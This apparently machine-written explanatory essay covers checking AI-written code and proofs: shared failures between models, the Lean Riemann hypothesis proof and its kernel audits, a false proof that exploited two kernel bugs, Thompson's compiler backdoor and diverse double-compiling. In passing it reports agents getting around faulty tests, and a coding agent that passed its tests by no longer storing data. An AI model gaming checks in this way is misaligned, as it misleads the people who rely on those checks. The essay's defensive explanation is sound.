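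Voting is the better measure because it reflects how many versions fail at once. The AI programs were individually more reliable than the students' programs, but less reliable when they voted in groups of three. Voting removed about 94 per cent of failures among the human versions and 66 per cent among the AI versions. These results come from only one specification, and a single widespread mistake accounts for much of the difference. The specification has also been public since 1986, so the models may have learned from existing programs for it.

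The widespread mistake was again in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (1, 0.1) and (2, 0), the circle through all three has a radius of about 5, but a circle of radius 1 centred on (1, 0) covers them all.

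Changing the programming language did little to prevent this, and the 16 identical failures were spread across all three languages. Changing the agent sometimes helped, but nobody could have known in advance which agent to choose. No program from OpenAI's Codex that passed the first 200 tests failed afterwards, so any group of three that included two such programs would have been right every time.

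A few of the recorded failures may not be mistakes. The specification allows two mathematically equivalent ways of comparing angles, but because computers round numbers, the two can give different answers in extremely close cases. Some programs written by Google's Gemini used a different one from Ron and colleagues' reference program, so they were counted as wrong when the answers differed.

### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

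Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of these choices in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages, using three kinds of prompt, one of which asked for an unconventional approach. The expected answers came from human-written programs. The researchers discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests, as a team would before putting a version into service.

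For each pair of solutions, the researchers compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected by chance. If two solutions each fail 4 tests out of 20, chance predicts 4 × 4 / 20 = 0.8 shared failures. On ordinary inputs, an average of 66 per cent of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance predicts. On extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem allowed, 72 per cent did. The calculation treats all tests within each group as equally hard, so the excess includes the effect Eckhardt and Lee described as well as any error patterns peculiar to language models.

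Nogueira and colleagues then combined the solutions by voting in groups of five. This raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. For groups from a single model, the figure was only 24 per cent. Mixing languages helped a little and mixing prompts made almost no difference, so varying the prompts given to one model is a poor substitute for adding another model.

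Groups of five solutions from one model, however, reached a reliability of 0.94, higher than the 0.91 for mixed groups, probably because the strongest models had the most solutions left to form groups from. Littlewood and colleagues warned about this trade-off, in which a program that differs more from the others may also be worse. Most of the 12 models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the pattern is more informative than the exact figures.

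Language models share errors outside programming too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looks at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and measures how often they chose the same wrong answer. On a four-option question, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The study found that errors were more correlated between models with the same developer or architecture, and between more accurate models.

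That last finding seems to conflict with Nogueira and colleagues, who found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. But they measured whether models failed the same tests, which can happen even when the wrong answers differ, while the multiple-choice study measured whether models gave the same wrong answer. A multiple-choice question may also offer one wrong option that is nearly right and so attracts the better models. The multiple-choice study mentions this as a limitation of its measure.

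*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that similarity between models makes AI judges less reliable. Its measure of similarity also corrects for accuracy, so two models don't count as similar merely because both are usually right. It differs from the earlier measure in counting agreement on correct answers and in using the probabilities that models assign to each option. Neither measure shows how often a judge will accept a particular program's mistake.

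### Tests that copy a bug

The same reasoning applies to tests, because working out what the answer should be for certain inputs amounts to writing a small part of the program again. In their 1990 reply, Knight and Leveson thought it likely that people who write test data would make the same common errors as programmers. They cited a study of eight program versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused the shared failures.

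AI-written tests can also go wrong in a way that Eckhardt and Lee's model does not cover, because the model assumes that on any given input, one writer's error has no effect on the other's. If a language model derives the expected result from the code, the test repeats any mistake in the code. This is how the tests in Charoosaei and colleagues' experiment came to treat faulty behavior as correct instead of revealing it.

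The tax example puts the two problems on the same scale. In each row below, the program is wrong on an average of 1 per cent of sales:

| How the tester gets the expected answer | Program and test both wrong |
|---|---|
| Copies what the program does | 1 sale in 100 |
| Reads the rule separately and finds the same part hard | 1 in 200 |
| Reads it separately, with errors spread evenly | 1 in 10,000 |
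| Uses a method that goes wrong only on other sales | None |

Hiding the code from the tester moves this example from the first row to the second, which halves the number of hidden errors. This takes little effort, and Ma's experiment shows that models can work without seeing the code, although their accuracy varies. A tester who has read the code can still help find cases that the program's author forgot, as in Sion and April's trial, but should take the expected answers from somewhere else.

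Getting beyond the second row requires a tester that has difficulty with different things than the code's writer does. The easiest option is a model from another family, and Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest that this helps somewhat. Bun's reviewers did not have this advantage because they were all sessions of the model that wrote the code. Using a different company's model does not always help, though. It brought no gain in Sion and April's trial, and models can acquire one another's tendencies through training data.

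A different checking method can help more. For the tax function, the tester could check that raising a price by one cent never raises the tax by more than one cent. The misread rule fails this check at $175, where the tax jumps from zero to almost $11. The tester can find the error without calculating the right tax on any coat, knowing only that the tax applies to the part of the price above some threshold. An accountant who works through the state's example would also find it.

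Comparing many versions can also expose a mistake that comparing two would miss. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, two programs from the group of 16 would have agreed on all 419 wrong answers, but comparing all 48 programs would have shown a disagreement each time, because 27 of them never failed. A person would then have had to settle only what the specification means by fitting three points inside a circle.

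## The Riemann hypothesis proof that a computer checked

A formal proof can also reduce a large amount of AI-written work to a short question for people to answer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He posted a four-page note and source code for Lean, the proof assistant that de Moura created, rather than a paper, as Maier (2026) describes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. Reading the code at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months.

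Lean's users accepted the proof within a day. The communities of Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct. Four days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. It passed its checks the next day, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

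### What the kernel checks

A formal proof goes all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. A computer usually does the checking because there are so many steps. Here is a very short one in Lean:

```lean
theorem twelve_is_even : ∃ k : Nat, 12 = k + k := ⟨6, rfl⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement that 12 is twice some whole number k, and everything after it is the proof, which uses 6 for k and has Lean check the arithmetic. If the proof used 7, Lean would reject it.

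Lean's proof kernel, a small program, makes this decision by checking every step. Each step must apply a rule of logic or use a result that the kernel has already accepted. The check doesn't depend on how anyone found the steps, so people can trust a proof that passes even if its writer is often wrong. De Moura recommends a kernel of a few thousand lines, short enough for people to audit completely.

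Someone who wants to rely on the theorem therefore needs to check the statement, the definitions it uses, the axioms, and the kernel.

### What the statement says

The zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part, and returns another. Its zeros, the inputs for which it returns 0, determine how the prime numbers are spread out. In words, Mathlib's version of the hypothesis is:

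```text
For every complex number s:
    if zeta(s) = 0,
    and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …,
    and s is not 1,
    then the real part of s is 1/2.
```

The second condition leaves out the "trivial" zeros, which mathematicians have long understood. The third is a precaution about the input 1. The zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns it one.

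If Mathlib's contributors had forgotten the second condition, the statement would be false, because −2 is a zero and its real part is not 1/2. No valid proof could then exist, and someone would probably have noticed the mistake. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a similar example, a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers when n is at least 3. This looks right but is false, because Lean's whole numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

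A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Mathematicians have confirmed by calculation that a very large number of zeros have real part 1/2. A statement that covered only those zeros would be true, and a kernel would accept a proof of it, but it would not be the Riemann hypothesis. Only a reader who knows what the hypothesis states can catch this kind of mistake.

In this case the reading was manageable. People had written the statement and the definitions behind it long before the proof, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted them. Loeffler and Stoll describe that project in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The release also proves a similar hypothesis for a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that the release supplied its own statements for these, so readers had more reason to examine them.

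### What an auditor does

The Lean and Mathlib communities, Rubinstein and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describe much the same procedure:

1. **Read the statement** and the definitions it depends on.
2. **Compile the code.** This can take a powerful machine. The Xena post's writer ran out of memory on Anthropic's earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and had to borrow a computer with 96 processor cores.
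3. **Compare statements.** A release could give a familiar name to a different claim. The auditor writes the intended statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and a program confirms that the release proves exactly that.
4. **List the axioms,** the claims that Lean accepts without proof. Lean lets a writer leave a gap by typing `sorry`, and the gap then appears in this list as an extra axiom. The Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard ones.
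5. **Run several kernels,** ideally by different programmers, on an exported copy of the proof. The copy contains only data, so malicious code in the original can't interfere.

The exported Riemann proof takes up about 62 gigabytes. A kernel called nanoda accepted it in just under 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, accepted it in a little over three. An older release of con-leche had neither accepted nor rejected the proof because that release didn't support one kind of definition the proof uses.

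Most mathematicians accept the three standard axioms. Lean's logic is free of contradictions if and only if standard set theory, with an added assumption about certain very large infinite sets, is too. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, recall this older result and show that the two systems also prove the same statements in a large part of mathematics.

AI wrote more of the checking equipment than one might expect:

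| Part | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| Statement about the zeta function, and its definitions | Mathlib's contributors |
| Statements about Dirichlet L-functions | Alpöge and Claude |
| The proof | Alpöge and Claude |
| Lean's official kernel | Lean's developers |
| nanoda | Chris Bailey |
| con-leche | Claude, under Joachim Breitner's supervision |
| con-ron, a translation of con-leche into Rust | AI, under Breitner's supervision |

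Sutherland and Rubinstein also ran their checks with Claude Code. De Moura has argued that a vendor has a conflict of interest if it supplies both the AI and the verification. Claude wrote both the proof and con-leche, one of the kernels that accepted it. But the official kernel and nanoda also accepted the proof, so the result doesn't depend on con-leche.

### When two kernels accepted a false proof

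Kernels are programs, and they have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted the disproof.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the failure to two unrelated bugs. The official kernel skipped a check on one part of a certain kind of definition. The old version of nanoda made that check but missed a wrong name in another kind of expression. The disproof exploited both bugs by putting an expression with such a wrong name in the part that the official kernel didn't check.

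An accidental mistake in a proof would be very unlikely to trigger a bug in both kernels at once. But a writer who searches for bugs can target both, so multiplying the kernels' failure rates understates the risk. Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the nanoda bug had become known shortly before, but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report.

A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its programmer had carried over that part of the design.

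Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second kernels help much. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a specialised AI to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This only partly answers Paulson, because Selsam was looking for faults in the kernel and nobody had used them to pass off a false theorem.

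Lean's developers have since tried to rule out such bugs by proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche as the first Lean kernel proved consistent, meaning that it can't accept a proof of a false statement. Claude wrote both the kernel and the consistency proof. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a bad proof through. The Rust translation guards against faults in the tools that build and run con-leche.

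Those tools can fail even when the kernel's logic is sound. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) found that a fault in how Lean splits up text made it mark a nonsense proof as correct.

AI agents might look for such bugs instead of doing the work, just as Vaid's agents got around a faulty test. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. A public collection now includes 36 Lean checkers, and fooling all of them is harder than fooling one.

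### When AI writes the definitions too

The Riemann hypothesis is unusually easy to state in Lean. Stating the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, took more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, according to the Xena post.

The post also describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of the structures mathematicians use to study symmetry. A company called Axiom produced the proof, using definitions from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines. When the post appeared in November 2026, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the most unusual groups.

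The post argues that the best evidence that these definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. That makes sense for careless mistakes, since a wrong entry in an exact list would usually make the theorem false. The proof is weaker evidence if the AI could change the definitions while looking for it, because the AI might settle on definitions that made the theorem easier to prove.

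Some Lean code also proves less than the accompanying paper. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 of them came with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper sets out to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and the post's writer has no reason to think the remaining checks would fail.

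A paper and a Lean proof can also contain different arguments. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish proving a theorem in Lean from faithfully translating a written proof of it. An AI translating a proof can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, doesn't follow the English proof. The Lean check therefore supports the theorem as stated in Lean, but not the written argument.

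The Riemann release avoided this problem because it had no written argument to match, but that leaves people little to learn from. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, which he wrote with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 other claims, which it doesn't prove. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has checked, but calls this basically an appeal to authority because he hasn't understood the reasons himself. That objection matters less for software, since someone who sorts a price list needs the right order but doesn't need to understand why it is right.

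### A sorting program that returns nothing

Proofs about programs work the same way, except that the statement is a specification of what the program must do. Suppose the clothes shop wants a program that sorts a list of prices, and the specification says only that the output must be in order, with no price higher than the one after it. Here is a program that meets it, with its proof:

```lean
def shop_sort (prices : List Nat) : List Nat := []

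theorem shop_sort_ordered (prices : List Nat) :
    (shop_sort prices).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program ignores the prices and returns an empty list. An empty list contains no two prices in the wrong order, so the theorem is true and every kernel would accept it.

The specification needs another clause. Requiring the output to have the same length as the input isn't enough, because a program could turn 30, 10, 20 into 0, 0, 0. If every output price must also appear in the input, the program could still return 10, 10, 10. The right clause is that the output must be a rearrangement of the input, with each price appearing as many times as before:

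```lean
(shop_sort prices).Perm prices
```

With both clauses, only 10, 20, 30 is acceptable. A proof then covers every possible list, which no test suite could do. Lists of just ten numbers, each with about 4.3 billion possible values, give roughly 10⁹⁶ inputs.

Even this specification leaves things out. A program that tried every rearrangement until it found an ordered one would satisfy it, but could be far too slow, because a list of 20 prices has about 2.4 quintillion rearrangements. And if the shop sorts whole product records by price, the specification doesn't determine which of two $40 shirts comes first. A customer who had already sorted the products by name might expect those with the same price to stay in that order.

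One way to test a specification is to write obviously wrong programs and see whether they satisfy it. Trying the empty-list program would have exposed the gap in seconds. But somebody has to think of those programs, much as a tester has to think of useful test cases.

### Specifications of real programs

Few real programs have a short, fixed specification that most programmers know, as sorting does. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy parts of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean. Python has a manual but no precise written definition, so in practice CPython's behavior defines the language. The manual gives little detail on odd cases, such as an object that changes a list of entries while Python is searching it.

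By November 2026, the agents had written 613,318 lines of Lean, but only 16 per cent of CPython had been through the whole process. At that rate, all of CPython would take almost four million lines. The agents tested each copied function against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent reviewed the result. The work produced 418 bug reports. About 55 describe behaviour that can crash Python or corrupt its memory, which any reasonable definition would count as a fault. Some of the others may be harder to settle without a precise definition of a fault.

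Specifications also change. The Riemann hypothesis has stayed the same since 1859, but American states send sales-tax vendors new test decks every quarter. If a state raises its tax threshold for clothing, the old proof is still valid, but it shows only that the program follows the previous law.

AI increasingly writes the specification along with the program. According to the website of *Formal*, a tool that checks code with Lean, the user's agent writes both the properties and the proofs. The site's main example is a function that wraps a position around a ring, so that position 7 on a ring of three places becomes position 1. The property to prove is that the result is at least 0 and less than the size of the ring. A function that always returned 0 would also satisfy this, just as the empty list satisfied the first sorting specification.

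The tool compares its Lean version with the actual code on five sample inputs. This checks whether the two agree, but not whether either does what the user wanted. The tool also searches for counterexamples to each property. For instance, it quickly refutes the claim that reversing a list leaves it unchanged. But this search can't catch a property that is true but too weak, because no counterexample exists.

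### De Moura's case for proof

De Moura argues that proof is the right way to check AI-written code because an agent can tailor a program to any fixed set of tests. A proof covers every input, so there is no unchecked case to exploit. The check also doesn't depend on who wrote the program or the proof. If each part of a system has a proof that it meets a shared specification, programmers can combine the parts without testing every combination.

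The main obstacle used to be cost. In 2009 an Australian team finished proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, met its specification. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of C and took roughly 20 person-years. Proving the C compiler CompCert correct took similarly specialised work. Few companies could spend so much on software that they would soon change again.

AI has changed this. De Moura describes how Claude, with little human guidance, rewrote the widely used compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026)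 gives the total length of the proofs as 180 million lines. They are about the compiled code, which is what the processor runs.

In the 1970s the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis also raised a social objection. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof by reading, discussing and reusing it, and that nobody would do this for long, dull proofs about programs. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) attributes the new interest in such proofs mainly to AI, which makes them easier to produce and leaves people with less understanding of their code. The Riemann case weakens the old objection, because mathematicians accepted the proof even though nobody had read it, once dozens of people had compiled it and experts had agreed on the statement.

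### Proving the wrong thing

The harder objection is that the specification may be wrong or incomplete. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that, because proofs have become easy to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications and to the models of programs that proofs use. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with such work, but the zlib proof illustrates their point. A compressor and decompressor that both returned every file unchanged would also give back the original, and the theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller or readable by other programs.

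The Lean version of zlib had passed the library's existing test suite, so there was other evidence that it worked. The theorem also applies only to files smaller than about 1.07 billion bytes. Claude chose this limit to make the proof work, and de Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it.

De Moura expects that attempting a proof will expose such errors. He cites Veil, a tool built on Lean for checking how networked computers reach agreement. Researchers using it found an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification that two other tools had missed. But a failed proof mostly exposes specifications that demand something false or impossible, and the empty-list program caused no failure.

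De Moura also suggests using a slow but simple program as the specification, which deals better with missing clauses. A simple sorting program could repeatedly take the lowest remaining price. It would give a complete answer for every list, so a fast version that returned an empty list would not match it. An accountant could also run a simple tax program on the state's worked example before anyone proved a fast version equivalent. If the simple program taxed the $200 coat at $12.50, the accountant would see the mistake at once.

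Proving that a program matches a simple version checks only the behavior being compared. De Moura describes an encryption library that gives correct answers but takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, which could help an attacker work out the key. A proof that the library returns the same answers as a simple version would miss this leak. To catch it, somebody has to know about the danger and add a timing requirement.

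Important requirements are sometimes too obvious for anyone to write down. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The faster version passed the tests, and a proof that it answered queries quickly would have passed too, unless the specification also required it to store the data.

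Proofs are therefore likely to cover the parts of a program that people can describe exactly, while other checks cover the rest. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but notes that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that such systems can still have bugs. Yang and colleagues found such bugs in CompCert, outside the proved parts. *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (Leangineering, 2026) describes an ordinary web application written entirely in Lean. The programmer proved only a few things about it, and two existing test suites, one for the server and one for the website, defined what it had to do.

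## Can a compiler be trusted if only other compilers built it?

Most reviews and proofs cover a program's source code, but a computer runs the file that a compiler makes from it. The compiler is also a program, and an earlier compiler usually built it. For instance, each version of the Rust compiler needs the previous one to build it, and a new version comes out every six weeks (matklad, *Reasonable Bootstrap*, 2023).

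Ken Thompson showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that a fault can pass from one compiler to the next without appearing in any current source code. Reading the source code is therefore not enough to tell whether a compiler is sound.

### A fault with no source

Thompson began with a harmless example. In C, `\v` stands for a vertical tab, the character with the number 11. Suppose a C compiler, itself written in C, doesn't yet recognise `\v`. Its programmer adds a line containing the number:

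```c
if (c == 'v') return 11;
```

The programmer builds the compiler, which now understands `\v`. The next version of the source can therefore use the abbreviation instead of the number:

```c
if (c == 'v') return '\v';
```

This source no longer contains the number 11, but every later compiler built from it still turns `\v` into 11, because the compiler that builds it does.

If the programmer had typed 12 by mistake, every later compiler would have inherited the 12. Nobody could find the mistake by reading the current source, because it would be identical to the correct version.

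Thompson used the same effect to pass on a deliberate fault. He changed a C compiler so that it added a secret password to Unix's login program. The compiler also recognised its own source and put both changes into the next compiler it built. Thompson could then delete the changes from the source, and each new compiler would still contain them. He had first read about the possibility in an Air Force review of an earlier operating system.

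In *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, the security researcher David A. Wheeler describes how Thompson's own trial ended. A bug made each new compiler one byte longer than the last. Its users noticed and experimented until the fault stopped copying itself, perhaps without ever realising what it was.

### Building the same source twice

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out a way to detect such faults, based on an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. Suppose somebody suspects their copy of tcc, a small C compiler, and has its source code and a copy of GCC. The check has three steps:

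1. Compile tcc's source with GCC. Call the result tcc-1.
2. Compile the same source again with tcc-1. Call the result tcc-2.
3. Compare tcc-2 with the suspect copy, bit by bit.

GCC and tcc translate source code into different instructions, so tcc-1 won't match the suspect copy. But if GCC translated tcc's source correctly, tcc-1 should behave as that source prescribes and compile any program into the same file that a sound copy of tcc would. When a sound copy compiles tcc's source, it produces an identical copy of itself, so tcc-2 should match the sound copy exactly.

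Suppose the suspect copy has inherited the wrong number for `\v`. GCC uses 11, so tcc-1 and tcc-2 do too. The suspect copy contains a 12 where tcc-2 contains an 11, and the comparison fails. Rebuilding the suspect copy with itself would not have revealed the error, because the new copy would also contain a 12.

The method depends on several conditions:

- **tcc is deterministic.** It must produce the same file every time it compiles the same source with the same settings.
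- **The source matches.** The tester needs the exact source, settings and libraries behind the suspect copy. If a different version of tcc built that copy, step 1 must use that version's source.
- **GCC compiles tcc correctly** and doesn't contain the same hidden fault.

Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to show that, under such conditions, a match means the suspect copy corresponds to its source. Somebody still has to read the source, since it may contain mistakes or malicious code, but source code is far easier to read than compiled instructions.

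The second compiler can be slow, lack features, or fail on other programs, since it only has to compile tcc correctly. It could even contain a different hidden fault, as long as that fault doesn't affect this build. If it mistranslates tcc, the outputs probably won't match, which is a false alarm rather than false reassurance. Anyone who wanted to hide a fault would have to corrupt both compilers in the same way, and the tester can choose the second one afterwards.

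Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs often fail together. Wheeler argues that this finding doesn't undermine the comparison, because the only input that matters here is the compiler's own source. He adds that a self-copying fault takes clever and deliberate programming, so two unrelated compilers are very unlikely to acquire the same one by accident. He concedes that the comparison would miss an ordinary mistake if both compilers mistranslated that source in the same way.

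### What Wheeler tested

Wheeler's test of tcc against GCC failed at first, for two reasons unrelated to tampering. tcc had a bug in how it converted certain numbers, so copies of tcc compiled by tcc wrote some instructions in a longer form than copies compiled by GCC. tcc also left two unused bytes after some constants unset, so their contents varied. After Wheeler changed the source to avoid both problems, the files matched exactly.

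To test whether his method catches a real hidden fault, Wheeler used two small Lisp compilers written by Wolfgang Goerigk, one of them deliberately corrupted. Both could rebuild themselves from the sound compiler's source code. The method produced a match for the sound compiler and a mismatch for the corrupted one. The differences included code that looked for a login program, which has no legitimate purpose in a compiler.

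The largest test used Intel's C compiler to check version 3.0.4 of GCC. Wheeler had hoped to check a copy of GCC from Fedora, a version of Linux, but the Fedora project had not recorded enough detail for anyone to rebuild it exactly, so he built his own copy. The first comparison failed because GCC's build process reused one library from an earlier stage instead of rebuilding it, contrary to GCC's documentation. After Wheeler corrected this, the results were identical.

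Wheeler trusted the other tools used to build GCC, such as the linker, although he notes that a tester could include them in the test. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to include them, because it shows that build tools other than compilers can also pass on a hidden fault.

Few people have used the method since. Wheeler describes one case outside his own work. The developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler, built it on three versions of Linux with three versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got the same file every time. He considers this limited evidence because the systems were so similar.

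### Getting the same file twice

The difficulty with Fedora's GCC is common. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source in the same way gets exactly the same file. Dates, folder names and the order in which a tool processes files can prevent this.

Reproducible builds are useful even without a second compiler. If several people build a program separately and get the same file that its developers published, nobody tampered with it on the developers' build machine. But if they all used the same faulty compiler, their files would contain the same fault and still match.

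Programmers made GCC and other GNU tools reproducible in the early 1990s, but much of that practice was later forgotten. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) dates the revival to 2011, with Bitcoin Core, whose developers wanted to show that nobody had altered the program to steal users' coins. The Tor Browser followed two years later.

Since May 2026, Debian, one of the most widely used versions of Linux, has automatically blocked new packages from its next version if they can't be reproduced, according to its *bits from the release team* (2026). It also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported that over 98 per cent of builds for that version were already reproducible.

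Python's public package collection, PyPI, is much further behind. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work, summarises Dietrich, Sun and colleagues' study of 12,180 popular releases. Only 15.4 per cent of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1 per cent of another's were identical to the published files. Many of the differences were harmless. Among rebuilds from equivalent source, a program that allows for such differences could show that 60.2 per cent of the first tool's and 78.9 per cent of the second's were equivalent to the originals. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, writes that Python still has no defined way to do reproducible builds, but thinks one could work without any effort from package uploaders.

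Reproducibility can also be lost over time. Nanni, Malka and colleagues, cited in the same Reproducible Builds summary, tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that had once been reproducible. They built 83 per cent, and 94 per cent of those still matched, or about 78 per cent overall. Most of the failed builds needed other software that was no longer available.

### Starting from 357 bytes

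People can also start from a program small enough to read and build everything else from source, instead of comparing two compilers. *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes how the developers of GNU Guix, another version of Linux, did this in 2023. Their seed, the compiled program they start from, is 357 bytes. An earlier seed was about 250 megabytes, and the developers called it practically impossible to audit.

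The seed, called hex0, turns pairs of digits and letters into bytes. A text file contains the same program written as such pairs, with a comment explaining each instruction. Since each pair corresponds to one byte, a reader can check the program against the text without trusting a compiler. The chain then runs as follows:

1. hex0 builds a series of slightly more capable tools, ending with M2-Planet, a compiler for simple C.
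2. M2-Planet builds GNU Mes, which contains a fuller C compiler.
3. Mes builds tcc, the compiler from Wheeler's first test.
4. With tcc, Guix builds GCC 2.95.3, an old version.
5. That version leads to GCC 4.9.4, and from there to the rest of the system, more than 22,000 packages in all.

The chain needs old versions of GCC because GCC has required a C++ compiler since 2013, and the early tools handle only C. Besides the seed, people have to trust the program that runs the first build steps, which is about 25 megabytes, or about 70,000 times the size of the seed. They also have to trust the existing Linux kernel and the processor that the chain runs on. Wheeler regards the two methods as complementary because a small seed leaves fewer compiled files to trust, and double-compiling can check those that remain.

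Few systems go this far. NixOS, a relative of Guix, still builds its standard system from about twenty ready-made programs, according to Malka and colleagues. In *Trusting your computing with Lance and Anton*, Bressers (2026) describes the difficulties of building software from nothing as something "almost nobody thinks about anymore".

Rust releases a new compiler every six weeks, each built with the one before. To let anyone rebuild a version without rebuilding all the earlier ones, matklad suggests publishing each compiler's source together with a copy compiled for a very simple imaginary processor. The compiled copy would still need a separate check, because it would be far too large to read and a faulty copy could reproduce itself exactly.

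### Two lines of descent

Neither method requires a perfect reference compiler. Double-compiling needs two compilers that haven't inherited the same fault, and the Guix method needs a starting point small enough for people to inspect completely.

AI has made it cheaper to create another line of compilers. Carlini's agents wrote a C compiler for about $20,000. It produces inefficient programs, but that wouldn't matter in Wheeler's test. The agents' model was trained on public code, including GCC's, but it couldn't have learned a fault like Thompson's from that code because the fault isn't in the source. A tester could use the compiler to check tcc or GNU Mes if it compiles them correctly. To check a current GCC, the tester would first have to build an older version written in C. The Rust compiler that built Carlini's compiler, and the Rust compiler's own ancestors, would also have to be free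 of the fault.

Training data can still pass on ordinary weaknesses, such as poor detection of faulty code, which Jones found, so two AI-written compilers might not be independent in that respect. A model also has no equivalent of the 357-byte seed, because nobody can read all its training data or work out its behaviour from the billions of numbers it consists of.

Exact comparison also stops working when AI writes the source. The blogger es617 points out that a compiler gives the same output for the same input, while a language model may not. Two correct tax functions written from the same guide will usually differ in their text, so a mismatch doesn't indicate a fault. Testers then have to use differential testing, which may miss the input that would expose a fault.

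These limits apply to the step from a person's request to source code. Once the source exists, people can check the rest of the chain with reproducible builds and double-compiling, whoever wrote the source. They couldn't do this if AI wrote machine instructions directly, as Elon Musk predicts in a claim that es617 discusses. There would be no source to review or to rebuild the program from.

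## Stack Overflow and the ageing stock of human-written answers

Reproducible builds and double-compiling can show that a program matches its source code. Programmers have long looked up what other programmers wrote to judge whether the source code uses a language or a library (ready-made code that other programs call) correctly. The best-known place to look is Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's technical questions, vote on the answers and correct them. It holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026).

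People have almost stopped adding to it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these counts from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
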